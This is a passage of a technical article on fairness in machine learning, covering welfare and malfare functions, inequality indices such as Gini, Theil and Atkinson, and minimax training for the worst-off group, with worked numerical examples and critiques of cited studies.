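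The power family satisfies independence of common scale only by giving special importance to zero, which makes the condition harder to defend than it looks. For Nagel's parent, p = −1 narrowly favours the city (20 and 10) over the suburb (25 and 9), but adding 10 to all four numbers makes the suburb win. Tilting has the opposite weakness. With λ = 0.1 the parent chooses the suburb, but doubling all four numbers switches the choice to the city, so a designer who tilts losses has to reset λ whenever the units change. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) tabulates which welfare functions remain usable under different assumptions about comparing people. Sums and minimums can remain usable without a meaningful zero, while the power functions in between appear only when ratios of benefits are meaningful.

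For predictions, the zero point of the benefit scale is often chosen for convenience. Heidari and colleagues, for example, add 1 in their benefit function for regression to keep benefits positive. If the benefits in the A and D example came from that function and the designer had added 2 instead, the switch would move from about −64 to about −144.

### Malfare: the same construction for losses

Most training minimises a loss, and it is tempting to turn each loss into a benefit by flipping its sign. But the power functions need non-negative inputs. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, applies the axioms to losses directly and calls the result malfare, a measure of overall harm. With group risks R and group weights w that add up to 1, it is

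M = (w₁R₁ᵖ + w₂R₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1.

The transfer principle reverses for malfare, so spreading harm more evenly must not increase it. This requires the exponent p to be at least 1. Malfare is the average risk at p = 1 and approaches the highest group risk as p goes to infinity. Under two further axioms, doubling every risk doubles malfare, and malfare is 1 when every group has a risk of 1. These axioms fix its scale, so malfare is in the same units as the risks.

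In the 90/10 example, the best prediction t satisfies t/(1 − t) = 9^(−1/(2p−1)). The earlier prioritarian answer, which squared the risks, is the case p = 2. With p = 10, the best prediction is 0.47, close to the minimax answer of 0.50. This formula weights each group by its size. If the two groups had equal weight, even p = 1 would give 0.50, so the weights can matter as much as the exponent.

Malfare and welfare can rank the same two models differently. Suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 1% and 9% under one model and 6% each under another. Malfare with p = 2 favours the equal model (6.0% against 6.4%). If we use accuracies instead, the groups get 99% and 91% under the first model and 94% each under the second, and the Nash product favours the unequal model. The welfare exponent would have to fall to about −11 to reverse that. The rankings differ because power functions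 respond to ratios, and 9% is nine times 1%, while 91% is only slightly less than 99%. Switching from error rates to accuracies while keeping a "moderate" exponent therefore gives much less priority to the worse-off group.

Cousins also gives a statistical argument for malfare. If every group's estimated risk is within 0.01 of the truth, then estimated malfare is too, for every p from 1 upwards. Welfare lacks this guarantee when a group's benefit is near zero. For two equal groups with benefits of 0 and 1, the geometric mean is 0, but estimating the first group's benefit as 0.01 raises it to 0.1.

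The guarantee does not help much when one group has very little data. Cousins trained a linear classifier on the Adult dataset to predict from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000, using five racial groups and values of p between 1 and 32. At p = 1 the model performed poorly for the small, marginalised groups. As p rose, training risk generally increased for white and Asian people and fell for the others. At first most of the improvement went to Black people (9.6% of the data). The risk for Native Americans (1.0%) was higher, but it dropped sharply only at larger exponents. This order makes sense because a group's influence on training is its weight times R^(p−1), where R is its risk, so a higher risk outweighs a tenfold difference in size only when p is large. Test results mostly improved for the high-risk groups as well, but the gap between training and test risk widened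 as p grew, which is unsurprising for groups of around 400 people.

Rigobon's experiments tilt the losses of individuals instead of groups, and the results are weaker. With logistic regression, only two of the five datasets showed a clear trade-off between average and worst individual loss. These were COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Florida, and a dataset on crime in US communities. In the other three, raising λ did little for the worst-off individual, and on the credit card default data it barely changed the model. On COMPAS, the average loss and the worst group loss rose together until the racial groups had nearly equal losses, so a method meant to protect the worst-off individuals hurt the worst-off group. The individuals with the highest losses are often the hardest to predict, and they may belong to any group.

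Tilting also does not find the lowest worst-case loss for a given average. Rigobon compares losses of 0.5, 2.75 and 2.75 with losses of 1, 2 and 3. Both average 2. Until λ reaches about 2.4, tilting favours the second set, whose losses vary less but whose highest loss is greater. (Rigobon states the two ranges the wrong way round.)

### How a welfare floor behaves

Heidari and colleagues justify their floor τ on the average of bᵅ with a thought experiment. The designer imagines being one of the people affected by the model's decisions, without knowing which one, and compares models by the expected utility of a risk-averse person in that position. A smaller α means more risk aversion. Because the average is taken over everyone in the training data, the method needs no group labels.

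The benefit function has to be linear in the prediction, which keeps the problem easy to solve. In linear regression the prediction is a linear function of the model's parameters, so each benefit is too. Raising a benefit to a power between 0 and 1 gives a concave function (one that curves downwards). A sum of concave functions is also concave, so if two sets of parameters both meet the welfare floor, any weighted average of them does too. The squared loss is convex, so a standard solver can find the best model without getting stuck at a local optimum.

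Classification is harder to handle because a yes/no decision jumps at the threshold. Heidari and colleagues replace the decision in the constraint with the model's raw score divided by 5. They also fix the length of the parameter vector at 1, since otherwise training could inflate everyone's apparent benefit without changing any decision. But fixing the length makes the constraint non-convex, because the average of two vectors of length 1 is usually shorter than 1. The guarantee of an exact and efficient solution therefore applies to their regression problem but not to the classification problem as they wrote it.

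They tested regression on 1,994 communities labelled with their violent crime rates, and classification on 5,278 COMPAS defendants. In both, they flipped the labels so that a higher prediction was better to receive. A COMPAS defendant got a benefit of 1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrongly unfavourable one and 1.5 for a wrongly favourable one.

As the floor τ rose, accuracy and inequality in benefits both fell, and both fell faster for smaller α. The gaps between racial groups in false negative and false positive rates also shrank. The gap between groups in average predictions fell to zero in classification, but in regression it fell at first and then rose back to about where it began.

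Much of this happened because the intercept, the constant added to every prediction, rose with τ. On COMPAS, if almost everyone gets the favourable label, every group has a false negative rate near 0% and a false positive rate near 100%, so both gaps close. In regression, by contrast, adding a constant cannot change the difference between two groups' average predictions. Heidari and colleagues prove that if a linear model can fit the data perfectly and the floor is above 1, the best solution is to add τ^(1/α) − 1 to every prediction. With α = 0.5 and τ = 1.1, everyone gets an extra 0.21. Everyone is equally well off in that case, so there is nobody to favour. Still, a shrinking error-rate gap is poor evidence that a welfare floor has helped the worst-off in particular.

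The allowed range of α also keeps the priority given to worse-off people mild. With α above 0, a gain for somebody with half the benefit of another person counts at most twice as much as the same gain for that other person. In the 90/10 example with a floor of 1, lowering α from 0.5 to 0 would raise the prediction only from 0.14 to about 0.20, well below the minimax prediction.

### Justifying the parameter

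One way to choose a welfare function is to ask people which trade-offs they would accept. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, surveyed 300 people in the UK. Acting as policymakers, participants chose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that left some people better off and others worse off. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not how. The share of people made worse off started at one in two and shrank until the participant accepted the unequal policy. Excluding choices that involved deaths, 87% of participants were averse to inequality, and their aversion had no significant link to their politics.

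The lives described to participants had typical ratings of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 out of 10. The median participant refused to let one person in five drop a step so that the others could rise a step, but accepted this for one in ten. Taken at face value, these ratings and choices imply an exponent between about −1.5 and −2.8 when everyone starts at 4, and between about −4.3 and −7.3 when everyone starts at 8. No single exponent fits both cases, but exponential tilting with λ between about 0.7 and 1.1 does. The typical participant therefore gave the worse-off far more priority than Heidari and colleagues' range of α allows, but far less than it takes to prefer A to D. Opinions varied widely, and for the most averse quarter, the choice starting from 8 implies an exponent of around −20 or lower.

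Copying such numbers into a training objective has several problems. People tend to overweight small probabilities, and correcting for this reduced the measured aversion considerably. The results also depend on whether one uses the median or the mean of participants' utility curves. The UK's average life satisfaction was 7.45, but giving everyone the same level would be just as good at 5.69 by the median curve and 6.53 by the mean curve. Finally, 73% of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, which is a problem for deriving α from personal risk aversion, as the veil-of-ignorance argument does.

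The exponent p could also be inferred from past decisions. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) show how to do this using a decision-maker's choices between pairs of options. If each person's weight is known, the number of choices needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. They tested the method on the estimated utilities of 18 stakeholders in a food-donation service, but they generated the choices themselves from preset exponents. The test therefore shows that the method can recover an exponent, not which exponent anybody holds. The method was less reliable at recovering negative exponents, which give the worst-off strong priority, than positive ones.

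A designer may not need to choose an exact value of p. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of decision policies that includes one close to the best achievable welfare for every p from minus infinity to 1. For a maternal health programme in India deciding which mothers to call, a single policy reached at least 92% of the best value at every exponent, and two reached 98%. In a simulated disaster-relief problem, one policy reached only 71%, and it took four to get above 99%. By this standard, model D alone covers the whole range in the example with five people, since even under maximin it scores 0.78 out of a possible 0.80. But a near-best welfare score can hide large differences in who benefits, and the policies found for the health programme treated age and education groups differently.

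Reporting results for a range of values also helps if the range is wide enough. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) studies how to allocate limited help among people who want to overturn an algorithm's decision. Lowering the parameter of its welfare function from 1 to 0.01 reduced total welfare by only 3.4%. The paper describes 0.01 as highly equity-focused, but if the parameter is a power exponent, 0.01 is close to the Nash product and far from maximin.

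All of this assumes that one parameter should apply in every situation. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) reject both that assumption and independence of common scale in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*. Hospitals, for example, normally put the sickest patients first, but in a disaster they switch to saving as many people as possible. Their function mixes the average and the minimum, and the weight on the minimum rises with the level of welfare that the function itself produces. In the simplest version, welfare is m/(1 + m − l), where m is the average chance of survival and l is the lowest. Suppose one plan gives two patients chances of 40% and 90%, and another gives them 55% and 70%. The second plan scores higher (0.58 against 0.52), but the first would score higher if all four chances were a tenth as high.

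Echenique and colleagues also characterise the opposite rule, under which priority for the worst-off grows as welfare falls. As an example, they cite governments that moved education spending towards vulnerable students during crises. The axioms allow either direction, so a designer who lets the parameter vary has to justify the direction as well as the size.

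## Measuring how unequally a model's benefits are spread

A welfare function goes up when people get more, and also when the same total is spread more evenly, whereas an inequality index measures only how evenly it is spread. Economists designed these indices for incomes, and *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* applies them to predictions. A benefit function first gives each person a number. The index then summarises how far apart the numbers are, with 0 meaning that everyone gets the same. An index can rank models by how unequally they spread benefits, whereas most fairness conditions, such as equal error rates, are either met or not, so they can't rank two models that both fail.

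### The main indices

For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ and a mean benefit of μ, the generalised entropy of order α is

E = Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1] / (nα(α − 1)).

At α = 2, this is half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The formula would divide by zero at α = 1 and α = 0, but it has a limit at each. The limit at 1 is the Theil index, (1/n) Σ (bᵢ/μ) ln(bᵢ/μ), and the limit at 0 is the mean log deviation, (1/n) Σ ln(μ/bᵢ).

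The index is more sensitive at higher orders to inequality among people with large benefits. Order 2, the usual choice for predictions, gives no special weight to the worst-off. For example, moving 0.5 from someone with a benefit of 2 to someone with a benefit of 1 lowers the index as much as moving 0.5 from someone with a benefit of 1 to someone with none.

The Gini index compares people in pairs. It is the average absolute difference between two people's benefits, divided by twice the mean:

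G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |bᵢ − bⱼ| / (2n²μ).

Atkinson's index starts from a welfare function. Let W be the power mean of the benefits with exponent p = 1 − β, so that a higher β gives more priority to the worse-off. The index is then

A = 1 − W/μ.

### Ten people and two classifiers

The main example in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* has ten people in three groups. A label of 1 is the better outcome, such as getting a loan, and the true label is the outcome the person deserves. The benefit is again the predicted label minus the true label, plus 1, so a correct decision gives a benefit of 1, an undeserved loan gives 2, and a wrongful refusal gives 0.

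| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C1 benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C2 benefit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

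Both classifiers have a mean benefit of 1, so generalised entropy of order 2 is (Σbᵢ² − 10)/20. The squares add up to 14 for C1 and 16 for C2, which gives 0.2 and 0.3. (The paper's own diagram of C1's benefits swaps the 0s and 2s, but this doesn't affect the totals.)

| Index | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised entropy, order 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Theil | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Gini | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Atkinson, β = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
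| Atkinson, β = 1 or more | 1 | 1 |

C2 is more unequal than C1 by every index except the last. With β at 1 or more, a single benefit of 0 makes W zero, so Atkinson's index reaches its maximum for both classifiers and can't separate them. The other indices agree, but simply counting errors would give the same ranking, since C1 gets four decisions wrong and C2 gets six. Each classifier makes as many mistakes in people's favour as against them, so the mean benefit is 1 and the order-2 index is exactly half the error rate.

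### From Atkinson's index to welfare

W is the benefit that would produce the same welfare as the actual distribution if everybody received it. Rearranging the definition of the index gives

W = μ × (1 − A),

so welfare is the mean benefit minus a percentage lost to inequality. Heidari and colleagues have four models in their example, two of which are the models A and D discussed earlier. With β = 0.5, the equation gives:

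| Model | Benefits | Mean | Index | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 each | 0.80 | 0 | 0.800 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.023 | 0.782 |
| C | 1 each | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.992 |

The index and the welfare function must rank two models the same way if the models have the same mean, and both rank A above B and C above D. They can disagree when the means differ. For example, the index ranks A above D, and it ties A with C even though everyone is better off under C.

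Generalised entropy of order α, with α between 0 and 1, ranks distributions the same way as Atkinson's index with β = 1 − α. Order 2 matches no Atkinson index because it would correspond to a power mean with p = 2, which increases with inequality.

The Gini index G corresponds to the welfare function μ × (1 − G), where μ is the mean benefit. This function is the average benefit of the worse-off person in a random pair, because the lower of two numbers is their average minus half their difference, and averaging that over all pairs of people gives μ × (1 − G). For C1 it is 0.68. The function belongs to the generalised Gini family, with weights that fall in equal steps from the worst-off person to the best-off.

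### Splitting the index by group

Generalised entropy, unlike the Gini index, divides exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. The between-group part is the index recalculated with each person's benefit replaced by their group's mean. The within-group part is a weighted sum of each group's own index, with weight (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α for group g.

Under C1, the group means are 1, 1.25 and 0.75. The between-group part is (2 × 1² + 4 × 1.25² + 4 × 0.75² − 10)/20 = 0.025, which leaves 0.175 within groups. Under C2, every group has a mean of 1, so the between-group part is zero and all 0.3 lies within groups. C2 therefore scores better on a measure that compares only group averages, even though it is more unequal overall and makes more mistakes.

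At order 2, the weights under C1 awkwardly count inequality within group 2 nearly three times as much as inequality within group 3, which is the same size but worse off. Group 2 has a weight of 0.625 and group 3 has 0.225. The mean log deviation instead weights each group by its share of the population.

Group size also affects the between-group part. In another example from *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, two groups make up 70% and 30% of the people who should get a negative label. One classifier has false positive rates of 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, and a second reverses them. If avoiding a false positive is the benefit, between-group inequality is 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The same gap therefore produces a lower score when the smaller group is worse off. Some applications avoid this by giving every group equal weight. *Offline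 Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), for instance, computes a between-group Gini directly from the groups' mean scores.

### How much of the inequality lies between groups

The same 2018 paper measured this split for three standard kinds of classifier, using the Adult income data (44,434 people after filtering) and COMPAS (5,786 defendants). With logistic regression on COMPAS, the overall index peaked near 0.6 as the approval threshold varied. The part due to inequality between groups defined by race and sex together peaked at 0.01. The between-group share grew when the researchers also divided people by age. Subdividing groups can never shrink this share, because it only moves inequality from within groups to between them.

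Even a serious gap between groups can produce a small share like that, because yes/no decisions create large differences between individuals under almost any rule. If two equally large groups have approval rates of 60% and 40%, and approval is the benefit, the overall index is 0.5 and the between-group part is 0.02. Most people would consider a gap of 20 percentage points serious, but it accounts for only 4% of the total.

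The paper also tested training that targets only the between-group part of inequality. It used a method by Zafar and colleagues to narrow the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white COMPAS defendants. As the constraint tightened, inequality between the groups fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Overall inequality also rose as the constraint tightened from 80% to 60% of its starting level.

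A related theorem in the paper concerns the model with the least overall inequality among those that meet some accuracy requirement. Any other model that meets the requirement and has less inequality between groups must have more within them, and the increase must be larger than the reduction. This is true almost by definition. The theorem compares other models with the least unequal one, so it doesn't imply that reducing gaps between groups leaves more inequality than ordinary training does.

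Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, found the same pattern in recommendations by language models. They scored how well four models recommended films, jobs and music to each user. For the best film recommender, Atkinson's index was 0.015 between 12 groups defined by sex, age and occupation, and 0.636 across individuals. But 62% of users scored zero because none of their recommendations matched a film they later liked, and that alone makes individual inequality very high. For jobs, the same model's between-group index was much higher, at 0.547, but the median group had only seven people, so chance could easily separate the averages.

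An inequality index computed across individuals can still carry some information about groups. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) studied likes and retweets for 174,600 Twitter authors during 2021. On days when the Gini index was higher, group averages tended to be further apart, with rank correlations of up to 0.61 for single attributes and 0.78 for pairs such as age and sex. The correlations were weaker for the ratio between the worst-off and best-off groups, which matters more if the concern is the worst-off.

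This correlation may arise because a few viral posts raise both inequality across individuals and the averages of their authors' groups. If so, it is weak evidence about what happens when a platform deliberately lowers the index. Ghosh and colleagues use an example with six invented people to show that the index and the group gap need not change together. Swapping two people's shares can remove the gap while the Gini index stays at 0.25, and transfers within groups can lower the index to 0.21 without changing the gap.

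### Scale and benefit values

All of these indices are scale-invariant, so multiplying every benefit by the same positive number doesn't change them. If everybody under C1 got half as much, the index would still be 0.2. This makes sense for comparing incomes in different currencies, but it means that an index doesn't change when everyone loses the same proportion of their benefit. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) describes the Gini index as reflecting Rawls's principle, but halving everyone's benefit also halves that of the worst-off, which any maximin rule would rank as worse. Levelling down can also improve an index, since cutting everyone to the lowest benefit brings it to zero.

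Adding a constant to every benefit, however, does change the result. If every benefit in the ten-person example were 1 higher, C1's index would drop from 0.2 to 0.05, even though the decisions would be the same. The indices need non-negative benefits, so a designer who thinks an unaffordable loan harms the borrower can't score it as −1 without adding a constant to every benefit, and the size of that constant affects how unequal the model appears.

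The values assigned to each kind of decision matter even more. The table below shows the scores of C1 and C2 for order 2 under each of three benefit functions.

| Benefit | C1 overall | C2 overall | C1 between groups | C2 between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction − truth + 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Correct decision | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Approval | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |

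By group, C2 looks better with the first benefit function, equal with the second and worse with the third.

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, use the second function, which reduces the overall index to (1/accuracy − 1)/2. Two models with the same accuracy therefore always get the same overall score, regardless of who bears the errors, and only the split by group adds information beyond accuracy.

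With the original benefit function, the least unequal model can be absurd. Approving all ten people would score 0.056, far below C1's 0.2, although it gets five decisions wrong instead of four. Undeserved approvals raise the mean, which shrinks the relative gaps, and nobody is left with zero. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* proves a more extreme version. If a lender can't tell applicants apart and only 10% would repay, approving everyone scores 0.012 and refusing everyone scores 0.056, even though refusing is right 90% of the time and approving only 10%. In the paper's experiments with real classifiers, the index also rose continually as the classifiers approved fewer people.

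### Using an index in training

Heidari and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no efficient way to limit an inequality index during training, and they offered their welfare floor as a practical substitute. In their regression setup, however, Atkinson's index can be limited efficiently. Keeping it at or below γ means requiring W ≥ (1 − γ)μ. Because W is concave and μ is linear, a standard solver can handle this constraint as easily as the welfare floor. Both constraints are harder to handle in classification.

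In *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) train a random mixture of classifiers to minimise the error rate while keeping generalised entropy below a limit. They define a mixture's entropy as the average of its classifiers' entropies, so both error and entropy are linear in the mixture's weights. Training is a repeated game in which one player turns a penalty for inequality on or off, and the other responds with the classifier that has the lowest penalised error. The final model picks at random from the classifiers chosen in all rounds.

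They tested this on Adult, COMPAS, bar exam results and the Dutch census. A stricter limit lowered the index and generally raised the error rate. The between-group part was again very small, and tightening the limit moved it in opposite directions on Adult and COMPAS. The gaps in error rates also moved in opposite directions on the two datasets, so limiting overall inequality did not reliably help the worse-served group. However, the second player could only choose among 201 decision thresholds for a single logistic regression. The experiment therefore varied only how many people a fixed scoring rule approved, and a method that could also change the scores might do better.

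Jin and colleagues also prove that the error in an index estimated from a sample shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the sample size. The guarantee is weaker for high orders and for benefits that differ greatly in relative terms. They therefore recommend using a low order and adding a fairly large constant to the benefits, but acknowledge that too large a constant makes unfairness hard to detect.

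### Diagnosing with an index, choosing with a welfare function

These problems matter less if researchers use the index only to diagnose inequality and choose the model with a welfare function. In *Fairboard*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) used seven indices diagnostically on 18 models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. Across 576 patients, the more accurate models also tended to have more equal scores, though not always, and one model ranked first for both accuracy and equality. This is partly because a higher mean lowers an index such as the order-2 one, even if the gap between patients stays the same. If two patients' scores rise from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.9, for example, the order-2 index falls by about a quarter. *Fairboard*'s league table combines average performance with such an index, so it partly counts the average twice.

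They also found that differences between patients explained 31% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure, while differences between models explained 4% to 22%. Some tumours are harder to outline whichever model a hospital uses. An inequality index of raw scores includes that difficulty, just as minimax risk includes noise, so a high value doesn't show that another model would have been fairer. *GF-Score* (2026) applies inequality measures to classes of objects rather than people, to check how evenly an image classifier's robustness guarantees cover them.

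When choosing between models, a designer can use W = μ × (1 − A) to weigh the mean benefit against the loss from inequality. Moving from model A to model D raises the mean benefit by 25% and loses 0.8% to inequality. If the candidates have similar means, the index alone is often enough. Heidari and colleagues compared five kinds of classifier on COMPAS, with mean benefits between 0.89 and 0.97, and Atkinson's index ranked them in the same order as welfare. Whether the designer uses the index or W, someone still has to choose β, which amounts to choosing the exponent p.

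## Training for the worst-off group when group membership is recorded

Minimising the highest group risk is harder than minimising an average, because the worst-off group can change whenever the model does. If the training data record each example's group, one can still minimise an average, but with group weights that differ from the groups' shares of the data. In the 90/10 example, ordinary training uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and predicts 0.1. With weights of 0.5 each, the same procedure predicts 0.5, the minimax answer. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, show that with convex losses and a convex class of models, every Pareto-optimal model minimises the weighted average risk for some set of weights. However, nobody knows the right weights in advance.

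### A game between two players

Diana and colleagues find the weights by treating training as a repeated game. One player, the learner, chooses a model. The other, the regulator, sets a weight λₖ for each group k, starting from the group's share of the data. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner finds the model h with the lowest weighted sum of group risks, Σ λₖRₖ(h).
2. The regulator multiplies each weight λₖ by e^(ηRₖ(h)), so groups with higher risk gain weight faster.

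The step size η shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the round number. The final output is a model chosen uniformly at random from those produced across all rounds.

In the 90/10 example, the learner's best prediction is the minority's share of the total weight. The first prediction is therefore 0.1, which gives a risk of 0.01 for the majority and 0.81 for the minority. The regulator multiplies the majority's weight by e^0.01 = 1.01 and the minority's by e^0.81 = 2.25. The weights become 0.909 and 0.225, so the next prediction is 0.225/1.134, or about 0.20.

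| Round | Step size | Minority's share of weight | Prediction | Majority risk | Minority risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

By the tenth round the prediction is 0.453 and the minority's risk is 0.30. A random choice among all ten models still gives the minority an expected risk of 0.45, because it includes the poor early ones.

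The worst group's average risk over the rounds ends up close to the minimax value for two reasons. First, the learner's weighted risk never exceeds the minimax value, because the learner could always have picked the minimax model, under which no group's risk exceeds that value. Second, exponential updating does almost as well for the regulator as putting all the weight on the group that turns out worst from the start.

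With K groups, losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable step size, the gap is at most ε after ln K/(2ε²) rounds. For two groups and a tolerance of 0.05, that is 139 rounds. Increasing the number of groups to eight raises the count only to 416, but tightening the tolerance to 0.01 with two groups raises it to 3,466. The standard proof assumes equal starting weights. If the weights start proportional to group size, as in the published algorithm, ln K becomes ln(1/p), where p is the smallest group's share, and the 139 rounds become 461 in the 90/10 example.

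### Why the guarantee covers regression but not classification

The proof requires the learner to find the exact best model for the current weights in every round. Linear regression with squared loss meets this requirement because the weighted loss is convex when no weight is negative, and exponential updates keep every weight positive. Comparable methods for equalising errors sometimes have to reward errors in a group that is doing too well, so they generally need negative weights, which make the loss non-convex.

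Classification does not meet the requirement because the error rate jumps whenever a prediction flips, and no efficient method minimises it exactly in general. Diana and colleagues instead use convex substitutes such as log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. With logistic regression, the game provably minimises the highest group log-loss, but not the highest group error rate. A group with a few very confident mistakes can have a high log-loss and a low error rate, so the regulator may favour a group whose error rate is not the highest. On data from a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, the two measures gave trade-off curves of similar shape, so the substitute seems to have worked there.

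### Minimising the average under a limit

A second algorithm solves the constraint form of the problem, with its limit γ on every group's risk. The learner now minimises Σ (pₖ + λₖ)Rₖ(h), where pₖ is the group's share of the data and λₖ is an extra weight that starts at zero. After each round, the regulator updates the extra weight to

λₖ ← max(λₖ + η(Rₖ(h) − γ), 0),

which raises it while the group is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the group is under the limit.

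With γ = 0.36 in the 90/10 example, the minority's first risk of 0.81 raises its extra weight to 0.45. The next prediction is then 0.55/1.45, or about 0.38. The extra weight eventually settles at 0.5, which gives a prediction of 0.4 and a minority risk equal to the limit of 0.36.

This final weight is also the price of a stricter limit. At γ = 0.36, lowering the limit by 0.01 raises the population average by about 0.005. The price increases as the limit approaches the minimax value:

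| Limit γ | Prediction | Population average | Extra weight on the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Diana and colleagues trace the trade-off on real data by running the second algorithm with a range of limits. They first run the minimax algorithm to find the lowest achievable limit. The highest limit worth considering is the worst group's risk under ordinary training.

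This version is proven to converge within (1/ε² + 2K)²/(4ε²) rounds. That is more than 16 million for two groups (K = 2) and a tolerance of ε = 0.05, so the bound isn't a practical guide to how long to run the method.

### Minimax against equal errors

On the COMPAS dataset, Diana and colleagues protected racial groups and both sexes at once. Under minimax, the highest group error was about 0.325 and the lowest was 0.295. When they equalised errors instead, every group's error rose to between 0.38 and 0.39.

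This result overstates how much error the equality requirement itself adds. The inputs included the group labels, so randomly flipping some of the minimax model's predictions for the better-served groups would have given every group an error of 0.325. The remaining gap of about 0.06 comes from the equal-error method and its linear classifier. Because it used the labels, the experiment also did not test the case where the law forbids them as inputs, although such bans are one of the paper's main arguments for a shared model.

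The second comparison used hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups. Equalising errors raised the error in winter and autumn to the minimax level without lowering it in spring or summer.

Both comparisons report errors on the training data. In separate tests that held out a quarter of the data, errors on the bicycle data were nearly the same in training and on new examples. On a large set of internet connections, the highest group error rose from 0.0022 in training to 0.0029 on new data, and a different group was the worst-off. These groups were large, but the COMPAS data had only 4,904 records, so errors for its smaller racial groups could be higher on new defendants than those reported.

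### Limits on false positives

Minimising only the highest false positive rate is trivial, because a model that predicts "no" for everybody has no false positives in any group, but such a model is useless. The second algorithm avoids this by minimising overall error while capping each group's false positive rate.

On the COMPAS training data, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Capping that rate at 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, only five percentage points lower than the 0.44 from a cap of zero, which allows no false positives.

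### Pareto-optimal minimax models

Minimax compares models only by their highest group risk, so a model can tie with one that Pareto-dominates it. Martinez and colleagues break such ties by requiring a minimax model to be Pareto-optimal as well. With three or more groups, more than one model may still qualify. Both models in the earlier leximin example, whose highest error was 30%, can meet the two requirements.

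They also derive the best predictor for any set of group weights μₐ, assuming unlimited data and an unrestricted class of models:

h(x) = Σ μₐ p(x|a) p(y|x,a) / Σ μₐ p(x|a).

For people with inputs x, the model predicts an average of the groups' outcome probabilities. A group counts for more in this average if its weight is high or if those inputs are common among its members. Each group's risk is its unavoidable noise plus a penalty for the distance between the average and the group's own outcome probabilities.

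The penalty disappears if people with the same inputs have the same outcome probabilities whatever their group, or if the inputs reveal the group. Groups compete only when neither condition holds, as in the 90/10 example. Better inputs can therefore remove the trade-off, which changing the weights can't do.

Their training algorithm, APStar, fits a model and finds the groups whose risk is at or above the lowest maximum group risk found so far. It then moves the group weights part of the way towards an equal split among those groups. In simulations it needed fewer rounds than exponential updating. However, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* that APStar is not guaranteed to converge.

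The largest gain was in using clinical notes to predict deaths in intensive care. Martinez and colleagues defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived. Including survival in the group definitions prevents the trivial solution of predicting that everyone survives, because that prediction would be wrong for every patient in the groups of those who died.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
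|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Groups sampled equally | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% |

Sampling the groups equally accounts for 48 of the 54 points gained by the worst group. The minimax search adds the other six but lowers average accuracy by three points. Much of the problem was therefore that deaths were rare in the data, and equal sampling is a much simpler way to address that.

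Minimax training brought small gains where ordinary training already did about as well as possible. On the Adult income data, logistic regression was less accurate for men than for women, and minimax training raised accuracy for men from 80.5% to 81.0%, a gain about as large as the variation between data splits. As this example shows, the group with the highest error need not be socially disadvantaged.

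### Sampling from the worst-off group

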